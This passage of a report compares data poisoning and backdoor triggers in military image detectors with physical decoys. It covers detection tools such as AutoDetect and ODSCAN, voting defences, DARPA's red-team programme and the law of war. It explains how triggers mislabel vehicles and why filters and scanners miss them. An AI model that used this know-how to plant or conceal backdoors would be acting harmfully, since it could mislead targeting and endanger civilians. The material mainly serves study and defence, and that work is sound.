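| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE | – | 0.924 | 0.939 |

PAD looks for image regions that don't fit their surroundings and needs no clean images, so its score of 0.902 on military vehicles is useful. It was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of the COCO images and a quarter of the PASCAL VOC images. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product. Three other methods from that field did no better than guessing on COCO. The TRACE figures come from its developers' own tests, and TRACE needs the trained detector as well as the images.

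The patches in this comparison were 25 pixels wide, the same as AutoDetect's window. On COCO, the AUROC fell to 0.802 for patches 20 pixels wide, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10. A 15-pixel window raised the AUROC for 15-pixel patches to 0.831, but a defender doesn't know the patch size in advance. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that very small patches can poison a detector, although their smallest patch did best in one of their own attack tests. A chessboard patch was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was harder.

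AutoDetect needs a small set of images that are known to be clean. For MilCivVeh, 99 were enough, which a person can check by hand. The team added all the patches digitally and did not test patches photographed on real vehicles. They also did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the filter would prevent. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect AutoDetect to work on poisoning without patches, such as the changed labels on people under umbrellas.

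### False alarms in a large archive

Exactly half of the test images were poisoned, because the team included every picture twice, once with the patch and once without. Poisoned images would probably be much rarer in a real archive, and then most of a filter's alarms would be false:

share of flags that are right = *r* × *d* ÷ (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Here *r* is the poisoning rate, *d* is the share of poisoned images the filter flags, and *f* is the share of clean images it flags by mistake. The table uses 5 million frames, *d* = 90% and *f* = 5%. These rates are illustrative, not AutoDetect's measured performance.

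| Poisoned frames | Poisoned frames flagged | Clean frames flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500,000 (50%) | 2,250,000 | 125,000 | 94.7% |
| 50,000 (1%) | 45,000 | 247,500 | 15.4% |
| 250 (0.005%) | 225 | 249,988 | 0.09% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, people would have to check 292,500 flagged frames. At ten seconds each, that would take one person about 810 hours, or 20 weeks. This is a lot of work but possible for a military archive. If only 250 frames were poisoned, reviewers would find one poisoned frame in about every 1,100 they checked, and they might well stop paying attention.

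Engineers could skip the review and delete everything the filter flagged. At a 1% poisoning rate, this would discard 5% of the clean data and leave 5,000 poisoned frames in 4.7 million, or about 0.1%. Whether 0.1% is safe depends on the attack. Cheng and colleagues altered only 0.16% of COCO to make detectors report hair dryers on empty ground.

The twentieth of clean frames that would be deleted would also be unrepresentative of the rest. The NSA guidance recommends removing images that deviate statistically from the others, but in military footage these may be the most valuable, such as the few pictures of a rare launcher or a tank under a metal shed. AutoDetect found the chessboard easily because such stark contrast is rare in ordinary scenes. It might therefore flag the genuine photographs of black-and-white striped trucks that engineers need for retraining.

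### Inspecting the trained model

A developer who uses someone else's model usually can't inspect the images it was trained on, but can examine the model itself. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways of doing this. In repeated rounds, the organisers gave research teams clean and backdoored models to practise on, then tested the teams' software on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

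Weight analysis is a search for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models, done without running the model on any images. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes how to do this with a simple linear classifier. The method is fast, but it works best on small models and needs reference models already known to be clean or backdoored. An army would have to train many object detectors of its own design, some with backdoors, before it could check a suspect one.

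Trigger inversion searches a model for a trigger that may not exist. The software puts a patch on a few clean images, measures how much the patch shifts the model towards a chosen error, such as calling a tank a truck, and adjusts the patch to increase the shift. If the software finds a patch that reliably causes the error, the model may have a backdoor.

The search takes much longer for detectors than for classifiers because the software has to check many boxes in each image as well as many pairs of classes. Older scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one detector, while a TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. The ODSCAN scanner first selects the most suspicious pairs of classes. It then concentrates on the boxes where the false class is gaining confidence and limits the search to patches with straight edges. This cuts the time to a few hundred seconds.

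ODSCAN's developers tested it on 594 detectors, 290 of them with backdoors, and it classified 94% correctly on average, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. On the hidden models, which are the better test, its AUROC was 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a later round with more varied detectors and data.

These scores have the same weakness as AutoDetect's, since about half of the models had backdoors. Suppose one borrowed model in a hundred has a backdoor, and the scanner is right 94% of the time on both backdoored and clean models. Then only about 14% of the models it flags would have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also found that scanners tended to overfit to a particular round and were very sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained, so an army couldn't assume the same accuracy for its own detectors.

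Some false alarms come from the accidental faults described earlier, which resemble backdoors although nobody planted them. In unpoisoned detectors, ODSCAN's search can find patches that cause the chosen error more than half of the time. In poisoned detectors, it often recovers only a rough copy of the planted trigger that works 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rates for the two kinds of detector overlap.

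A trigger meant for the battlefield may be easier to find than a digital one. The final report includes a theoretical argument that detectability depends on how much the backdoored model's behaviour differs from a normal model's. A trigger that still works after slight changes causes a larger difference. A battlefield trigger has to work from many angles and distances, so by this argument it should be easier to detect. The ODSCAN experiments don't test this with physical triggers.

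Engineers may be able to detect a backdoor but not remove it. TrojAI's teams tried training the model further, removing parts of the network, and training a new model to copy the old one's normal behaviour. These methods could weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. An army with its own clean data may do better to discard a borrowed model than to repair it.

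### Training that limits the damage

Engineers can also try to make training less sensitive to poisoned images they haven't found. Reese and colleagues describe a method that trains two models. The first learns misleading associations, such as the link between a trigger and a false label, and the second learns to classify images without relying on those associations. This presumably works only if the trigger is easier to learn than the vehicle's shape.

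The NSA guidance suggests adding clean images until they outnumber a small set of poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poison. This could dilute random labelling errors but, as explained earlier, should be less effective against a backdoor with false labels.

Voting offers a guarantee that can be worked out in advance. Suppose engineers divide the training set into 100 separate parts, train one detector on each, and let the detectors vote on every object. For one object, 70 vote "tank" and 30 vote "truck". Each poisoned image is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Every changed vote narrows the lead by two. After 19 changes, the result is 51 to 49, and "tank" still wins. A twentieth would produce a tie. In general:

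poisoned images tolerated < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

The guarantee covers every kind of poisoning, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but only up to 19 images, or 0.0004% of a collection of 5 million frames. If the opponent had poisoned 50,000 frames and they were spread evenly, each part would contain 500 of them, the same 1% as before, and all 100 detectors could learn the trigger. In practice, the vote would probably withstand many more than 19 poisoned images, since a single one rarely corrupts a detector, but this isn't guaranteed.

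Dividing the data by flight would make the guarantee more useful. If all the frames from one drone flight go into the same part, 19 flights can't change the result, even if each one recorded 600 frames of a marked truck. A decoy that stood in a field for a month could still appear in far more than 19 flights.

Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy and requires more computing power. Each detector trains on only 50,000 of the 5 million frames, so a launcher that appears in 900 frames would appear in about nine of each detector's frames. A small drone can't run 100 detectors at once, though a server that analyses recorded video might be able to.

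The NSA recommends combining several distinct models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This works only if the models train on different data, because even models with different designs could all learn the same trigger from the same poisoned frames.

### Tests on trusted images

The test images should come from outside the suspect archive and be labelled by people who know what each object was. For example, an army could use its own drones to photograph captured vehicles and wrecked decoys. Liezenga and colleagues expect such a test to expose mislabelling on the scale their attack needed, at least 20% of the images. If the test includes confirmed decoys, it also shows how often the detector marks them as tanks.

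Rare classes need enough test images of their own. Suppose a detector trained on clean data finds 70% of launchers and one trained on poisoned data finds 50%. With ten test images, the clean detector would find five or fewer about 15% of the time, so a poor result would be weak evidence of poisoning. With 100 images, engineers would expect about 70 detections from the clean detector and 50 from the poisoned one, and could easily tell them apart.

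The NSA guidance calls for new tests whenever new data enters the model. For a collection like Ukraine's, which grows continuously, that means testing every retrained version. The guidance also suggests that a slow decline in performance probably comes from changing conditions, while an abrupt one more likely points to an attack. This rule is weak in war because a new paint scheme can lower a detector's score within days without anyone touching the training data, and a patient opponent could add poisoned frames slowly.

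Engineers could test for a backdoor by adding any unexplained markings seen on enemy vehicles to correctly labelled test images and checking whether the detector's output changed. This would work only for triggers that the opponent had already shown.

### Checking whether a tank is real

None of the image or model filters is designed to recognise a decoy. AutoDetect looks for patterns that don't belong in a photograph, and a photograph of an inflatable tank in a field contains none. Identifying the decoy takes information from another sensor or another day.

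There appear to be no published figures for how often thermal cameras or radar distinguish modern decoys from real vehicles, so their value has to be estimated. If each sensor exposed 80% of decoys and their failures were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But manufacturers that add both heating pads and metallic paint to a decoy are trying to fool both sensors, so the failures would tend to occur together. In the worst case, the second sensor would catch nothing that the first missed, and 20% of decoys would get past both.

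Software that reads the second sensor can also be fooled. Xu and colleagues report that digitally altered radar images made to deceive one recognition model tended to deceive others more readily than altered photographs did, which they take as a sign that radar models are easier to attack. In another experiment they cite, slight changes to a hyperspectral image, which records many narrow bands of colour, cut a network's accuracy to 35%. Those attacks changed image files, so they don't show that a physical decoy could fool the software.

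Repeated observation can help identify decoys without an extra sensor. If the record includes the time and place of each frame, software can group the frames by location and find an apparent launcher that hasn't moved for a month. A lack of fresh tracks, crews or supply trucks would add to the suspicion. But a real launcher may also stay parked, and soldiers can move an inflatable decoy overnight. There appear to be no public error rates for this method either.

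Labelling frames of perfect decoys as decoys can make a camera-only detector miss real tanks, as calculated earlier. An army that has identified these frames can avoid this by leaving them out of training. The detector would then mark both tanks and decoys, and a person or a second sensor would have to separate them. Frames of decoys with a visible flaw are worth keeping, with correct labels.

### Testing battlefield AI

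The 2025 guidance deals mainly with data and how organisations handle it. ExecutiveGov also points to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for "secure-by-design, robust and resilient AI systems" in national security and for agencies to share information about threats. Neither document includes a test of whether a particular weapon's detector can be fooled.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans to create a team that would attack the American military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, according to its programme page, *SABER*. The team is to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract under the programme, which will combine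 physical deception with cyberattacks and electronic warfare.

The tests are meant to be more realistic than most published experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers have to consider effects on several sensors, so a patch that fools only the colour camera may not be enough. They will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

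DARPA started the programme because such attacks had hardly been tested in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and could see inside the AI. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerability to them. According to the programme page, nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown".

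## Whether an opponent would choose poisoning over decoys

An army that wants to mislead an enemy's detector can put out an inflatable tank within a day. To poison the detector, it has to get misleading images or labels into the training set, wait for the enemy to retrain, and hope that the new version makes the intended errors. Decoys therefore look like the better choice for most purposes. Poisoning's main advantage is scale, because one success could affect every drone that runs the same detector.

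### What each method demands

Poisoning an army's own archive is different enough from poisoning public material the army might borrow that the two are listed separately. The entries below are estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections, because nobody has published a measured comparison.

| | Decoys and disguises | Poisoned public data or models | Poisoning the army's own archive |
|---|---|---|---|
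| Access | The opponent's own ground | A website, dataset or model | An insider or a break-in |
| Knowledge | What the enemy's sensors can see | Which outside material the enemy borrows | How the enemy selects, labels and stores frames |
| Main cost | Materials and labour for each object | Little to post, but it may never reach the detector | Recruiting the insider or breaking in |
| Delay | Hours or days | Possibly years | At least until the next retraining |
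| Evidence of success | A wasted missile, often on video | Almost none | Little, unless the insider can test the detector |
| After retraining | Weaker, if the enemy labels new examples correctly | Uncertain | Still there while the poisoned images stay in the set |
| If the enemy finds out | One decoy and some surprise lost | Planted material lost | Insider lost, and probably an audit of the archive |

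Poisoning has to succeed at more stages than a decoy does. The altered images must enter the training set, they must carry the labels the opponent wants, the detector must learn the intended fault from them, the targeted military must put that version into service, and its drones must see the trigger clearly enough. If each of these five stages had an independent 70% chance, the plan would work 17% of the time, and a success would have to be worth about six times the cost of the attempt to break even. A decoy has two stages, since the targeted military must see it and believe it, and at the same odds it would work 49% of the time. The 70% is invented, but every added stage that can fail lowers the chance of success.

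The cost per vehicle favours poisoning, because a thousand decoys cost roughly a thousand times as much as one, whereas a working backdoor could protect a thousand vehicles for the price of a thousand printed squares. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* points out that cyberattacks often take less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training AI systems. But a plywood decoy howitzer costs under $1,000, and the price of an agent in an enemy's labelling team isn't public.

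It is much harder to check whether poisoning has worked. Metinvest can judge a decoy by how soon the Russians destroy it. A poisoner never sees the enemy detector's output and has to infer it from which vehicles the enemy attacks. Suppose a detector finds 70% of ordinary vehicles, the rate Ukraine claims for its own, and a trigger halves that to 35%. Even if the poisoner knew which vehicles the detector had found, it would have to send about 30 with the trigger and 30 without it past the drones to have an 80% chance of confirming the effect by the usual statistical standard. Human operators who spot vehicles the detector missed would make the effect even harder to measure.

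Cyber attackers in general have had a similar problem. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that they have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence, which is one reason these operations have seldom had broad strategic effects. He expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

Testing a backdoor also risks giving it away. If the enemy films a marked vehicle and labels it correctly, training on that image could weaken the trigger. An opponent might therefore keep the trigger hidden until a major offensive. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and warns that it lets adversaries prepare an effect long before they need it. But during the wait, the enemy may change its object classes, adopt a new detector or delete old footage. The opponent can't check whether the backdoor still works without showing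 the trigger to the enemy's drones.

### RAND's sceptical study

The most detailed sceptical study is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective.

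The team imagined an American force searching for one valuable enemy asset with software that reads camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. The enemy would try to make the software miss the asset. The team then tested attacks on each of the three sources.

#### Patches on a Jeep

For the camera tests, a Jeep Wrangler stood in for the asset. The team drove it around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patterns on the patches were computed to confuse the detectors, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

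The test favored the attacker because the team had full access to the three detectors, all based on Faster R-CNN and each trained on a different set of overhead images. When the team added the patches digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only up to a height of about 100 feet, above which the camera could not resolve their patterns. At 100 feet, two of the detectors no longer boxed the Jeep correctly, and one image shows it marked as two objects.

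Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft may watch, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. They also calculate that if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

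The Jeep test was small. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, two weren't designed for desert, and one often misidentified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The study describes the physical results in words and sample images, without detection rates, so the 100-foot limit is a rough observation about these patches and this camera.

#### Knowledge, radar and ordinary methods

In a separate experiment, the team measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 that was right 73% of the time, then altered the test images. They cut its accuracy to 8% with perfect knowledge of the classifier, and to 18% without access to its design or training data. Secrecy protected the classifier very little, which weakens the argument that attackers need too much knowledge. But the attacker could change every pixel, which an army in the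 field can't do.

The radar tests were simulations with metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots on radar. A reflector about a foot wide at the centre of each vehicle lowered a detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its mAP to 56. The reflectors would also attract attention, and an army that noticed a cluster of bright spots could send a drone to look.

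The claim that ordinary methods are often more effective rests partly on a test with sound recordings. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings, 70% after a calculated attack, and 32% after the sampling rate was lowered, which discards some of the sound. But the calculated attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, so the test put it at a disadvantage. The researchers did not make a similar comparison between patches and camouflage netting.

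#### From evasion to poisoning

The findings on visibility also apply to backdoors, since the camera has to resolve the trigger. But the 100-foot limit may not apply, because the patches had detailed patterns that blur quickly with distance, while a poisoner can train a detector to respond to a plain square.

Zhang and colleagues left attacks on image files out of the study because such attacks require a break-in, and an attacker who has broken in could do something more destructive. This is a serious reason to doubt that an opponent would poison an army's own archive. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on the data, algorithms and computers behind military AI, so the same opponent could also bomb a server or jam a signal. But an army notices a wiped archive at once and can restore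 a backup, while poisoned labels might go unnoticed through several rounds of training. The objection doesn't apply to public datasets, which an attacker can reach without a break-in.

RAND found that an army could quickly undo the effect of the reflectors by training its detector on examples of them. But a backdoor enters the detector through training, so retraining on the same poisoned archive would plant it again. Engineers would have to remove the poisoned images or add enough correctly labelled pictures of the trigger.

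The study doesn't establish that decoys are better than poisoning, because it tested neither. It covers only attempts to make software miss something, and leaves decoys to future work. According to a note in the study, one weakness of decoys is that they give the other side examples it can train on immediately.

### Evasion against poisoning in a simulation

Strom (2021) compared the two kinds of attack in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College. He imagined an army that trains software to recognise military vehicles using pictures from the web. The army's opponent can either plant altered but correctly labelled pictures there or change the camouflage on its own real vehicles.

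Strom's experiment used points on a flat surface rather than pictures. He generated two groups of points and trained a simple classifier to separate them with a straight line. For an evasion attack, he moved one new point just far enough to land on the wrong side of the line. For a poisoning attack, he left the new point where it was and altered one training point so much that the line shifted past the new point. In 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large as the evasion change.

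Some arithmetic shows why. In the simplest version of such a classifier, the line lies halfway between the averages of the two groups. If each group has *n* training points, moving one of them by a distance *D* moves its group's average by *D*/*n* and the line by half of that. To shift the line by a distance *d*, the attacker needs:

*D* = 2*n* × *d*

With 80 points in each group, the training point has to move 160 times as far as the line, and with 1,000 it has to move 2,000 times as far. The ratio in the thesis therefore depends on the size of the training set as well as the type of attack. An attacker who can alter 1% of one group's points has to move each of them 200 times as far as the line, however large the set is. Strom's classifier also depends on the spread of the points, so this only approximates his calculation.

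Poisoning was also easier to notice, because the poisoned classifiers were on average 77.5% as accurate on ordinary data as they had been before, whereas evasion left the classifier unchanged. Strom also reports that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data, not the exact training points, was at a considerable disadvantage.

This result favours evasion but has little bearing on backdoors. Strom's attacker had to move the line through a region full of clean examples. Clean examples do much less to counteract a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. Strom was less successful when he tried to repeat the comparison with a second type of classifier, and he suggests that better code and a better choice of targets would allow a fairer test. He recommends that the Pentagon study both methods and combinations of them.

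### The case for poisoning

In the Lieber Institute article that proposes covert poisoning, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that poisoning costs little to carry out and a lot to detect and repair. It could also work without anyone noticing a specific error, since commanders who stop trusting their targeting software may go back to slower human methods. Conti gives no figures for either side's costs.

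Conti thinks an engineer inside the enemy's AI programme would have the best chance of success, though he calls this the most difficult and riskiest approach. As evidence of the opportunity, he notes that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. But people who stay in America don't work in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of access to Chinese training data. He claims only that corrupted data may raise the statistical chance that an enemy model misidentifies something, especially in combination with camouflage and decoys.

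Hershkovitz argues more broadly that a poisoner may only have to leave corrupted material where a future AI system is likely to collect it, whereas an influence campaign needs people to see its material and a conventional cyberattack usually needs a way into a protected system. This argument applies less to a detector that an army trains on its own drone footage.

Another advantage for the poisoner is that the victim may not recognise an attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios of attacks on military AI and critical infrastructure. According to the study, such attacks may give the attacker an advantage over the defender, and they are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions or trace to an attacker. Decoys offer less cover, because an inflatable tank is clearly a deliberate deception once it is discovered.

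The same uncertainty can hurt the attacker. RAND warns that it creates opportunities for miscalculation, so a government might blame an innocent rival for an ordinary malfunction. The study also finds that perceived vulnerability is enough to damage a country's credibility with allies and enemies. If so, an opponent that spread a rumour that it had poisoned a detector could gain part of the benefit Conti describes. RAND's conclusions come from scenarios about attacks on AI in general, not from observations of poisoned image detectors.

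#### Chinese plans and exercises

Chinese military writers treat poisoning and physical deception as parts of one effort, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides what it calls counter-AI warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include planting corrupted examples and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar and thermal cameras. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoors as techniques.

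The exercises Defense One describes used decoys. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of troops and units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them, which revealed the positions of its own guns. By the time the organisers stopped the exercise, that side had lost more than half of its firing units. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment also added real and fake targets to its drills, so pilots had to practise telling them apart.

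The products Chinese companies sell follow a similar pattern. They include camouflage that works against several sensors, radar reflectors and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. The companies also sell software that tests AI models for weaknesses. They market it as a defence, but it could also help an attacker. None of this shows that the PLA can get poisoned images into a foreign army's archive.

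American proposals for deception don't always involve poisoning either. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises another RAND report, which recommends investing in AI tools that coordinate deception against an enemy's sensors. An army could use such tools to decide where and when to move its decoys, without tampering with anyone's training data.

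### Intent, capability and use

| | Stated intent | Demonstrated capability | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and disguises | Armies and manufacturers openly describe them as deception | People have mistaken replicas for real equipment; the effect on detectors in the field is mostly unmeasured | Common in current wars |
| Poisoning of military image detectors | PLA writing; Conti's personal proposal | Experiments, mostly on civilian images | No confirmed public case in the works discussed here |

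Some warnings make the evidence for poisoning look stronger by counting evasion attacks as examples of it. A January 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, says that data poisoning "is not theoretical" and cites two real-world cases: Google's AI mistook a turtle for a rifle, and a Chinese firm got a Tesla to drive into oncoming traffic. But Zhang and colleagues explain that the turtle was a 3D-printed model with a specially calculated pattern, which fooled a program that was already trained. The article doesn't describe any change to the training data in the Tesla case.

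The same article describes a genuine poisoning experiment at Texas A&M University. Researchers trained a program on pictures of stop signs, some with a hidden pattern, so that it would later mistake a speed-limit sign bearing that pattern for a stop sign. They reported success rates of up to 100%. This is evidence of what poisoning can do in a laboratory, but the researchers didn't attack a car or a military system.

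Neither Conti nor Defense One describes a confirmed case of someone poisoning a military image dataset. None of Hershkovitz's four main cases is one either, although he calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". As with label sabotage, secrecy could hide real cases. If each successful operation had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten such operations all stayed secret. Still, without a public case, nobody outside government can point to poisoning that worked in war.

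### Lawful deception and civilian harm

The law of war allows a great deal of deception. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses, so an inflatable tank is lawful in itself. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined this 1977 treaty, but the United States has not ratified it. The treaty doesn't mention training data, but a trigger that makes a detector classify a tank as a military truck seems close to camouflage, since neither vehicle has any special protection.

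The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to believe that the law protects someone or something and then betraying that trust. Suppose a trigger makes a detector classify a rocket launcher as an ambulance, the drone holds its fire, and the launcher's crew then kills enemy soldiers. A lawyer could call this perfidy because the crew got the chance to attack by imitating a protected vehicle. Another could reply that the treaty refers to an adversary's confidence and that no person was deceived, since anyone watching the video would have seen a launcher. The treaty doesn't settle whether deceiving software counts.

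A poisoned detector could also direct fire at civilians. TNO's poisoned detectors often labelled other vehicles "military truck" even without the trigger, and on a real road some of those vehicles would be civilian cars. Decoys can also draw fire towards civilians if they stand beside houses, but their owner can put them in an empty field, whereas a poisoner can't control where the enemy's detector makes mistakes.

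The side that fires would still be responsible for its decision. Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. An army that suspected its detector was unreliable and let it choose targets anyway would struggle to blame the poisoner. Its defence would be much stronger if it had tested the detector properly and a person had checked the video.

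The poisoner's responsibility depends partly on what it intended and could foresee. A government that deliberately trained an enemy's detector to mark school buses as tanks would be using the enemy's weapons to attack civilians. Accidental harm is harder to judge, because Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence and changing a label isn't violent in itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by legal experts, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. Poisoning a targeting system could meet that standard. The poisoner and the government using the system might then each be responsible for its own conduct.

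Conti discusses the risk to civilians but not the rules on ruses and perfidy. He warns that if a corrupted system harmed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States. He recommends poisoning only systems with a military purpose and designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He considers these limits good policy in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict wouldn't strictly apply. Under American law, such a covert operation would also need the president's formal approval and notification to Congress.

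Bresnick and Probasco similarly argue that a military that means only to fool a targeting system may end up causing civilian deaths and escalation. Investigators would first have to establish that someone had poisoned the detector. If they couldn't tell poisoning from an ordinary error, as RAND's study suggests may happen, the army that fired would probably be the only one held responsible for the deaths.
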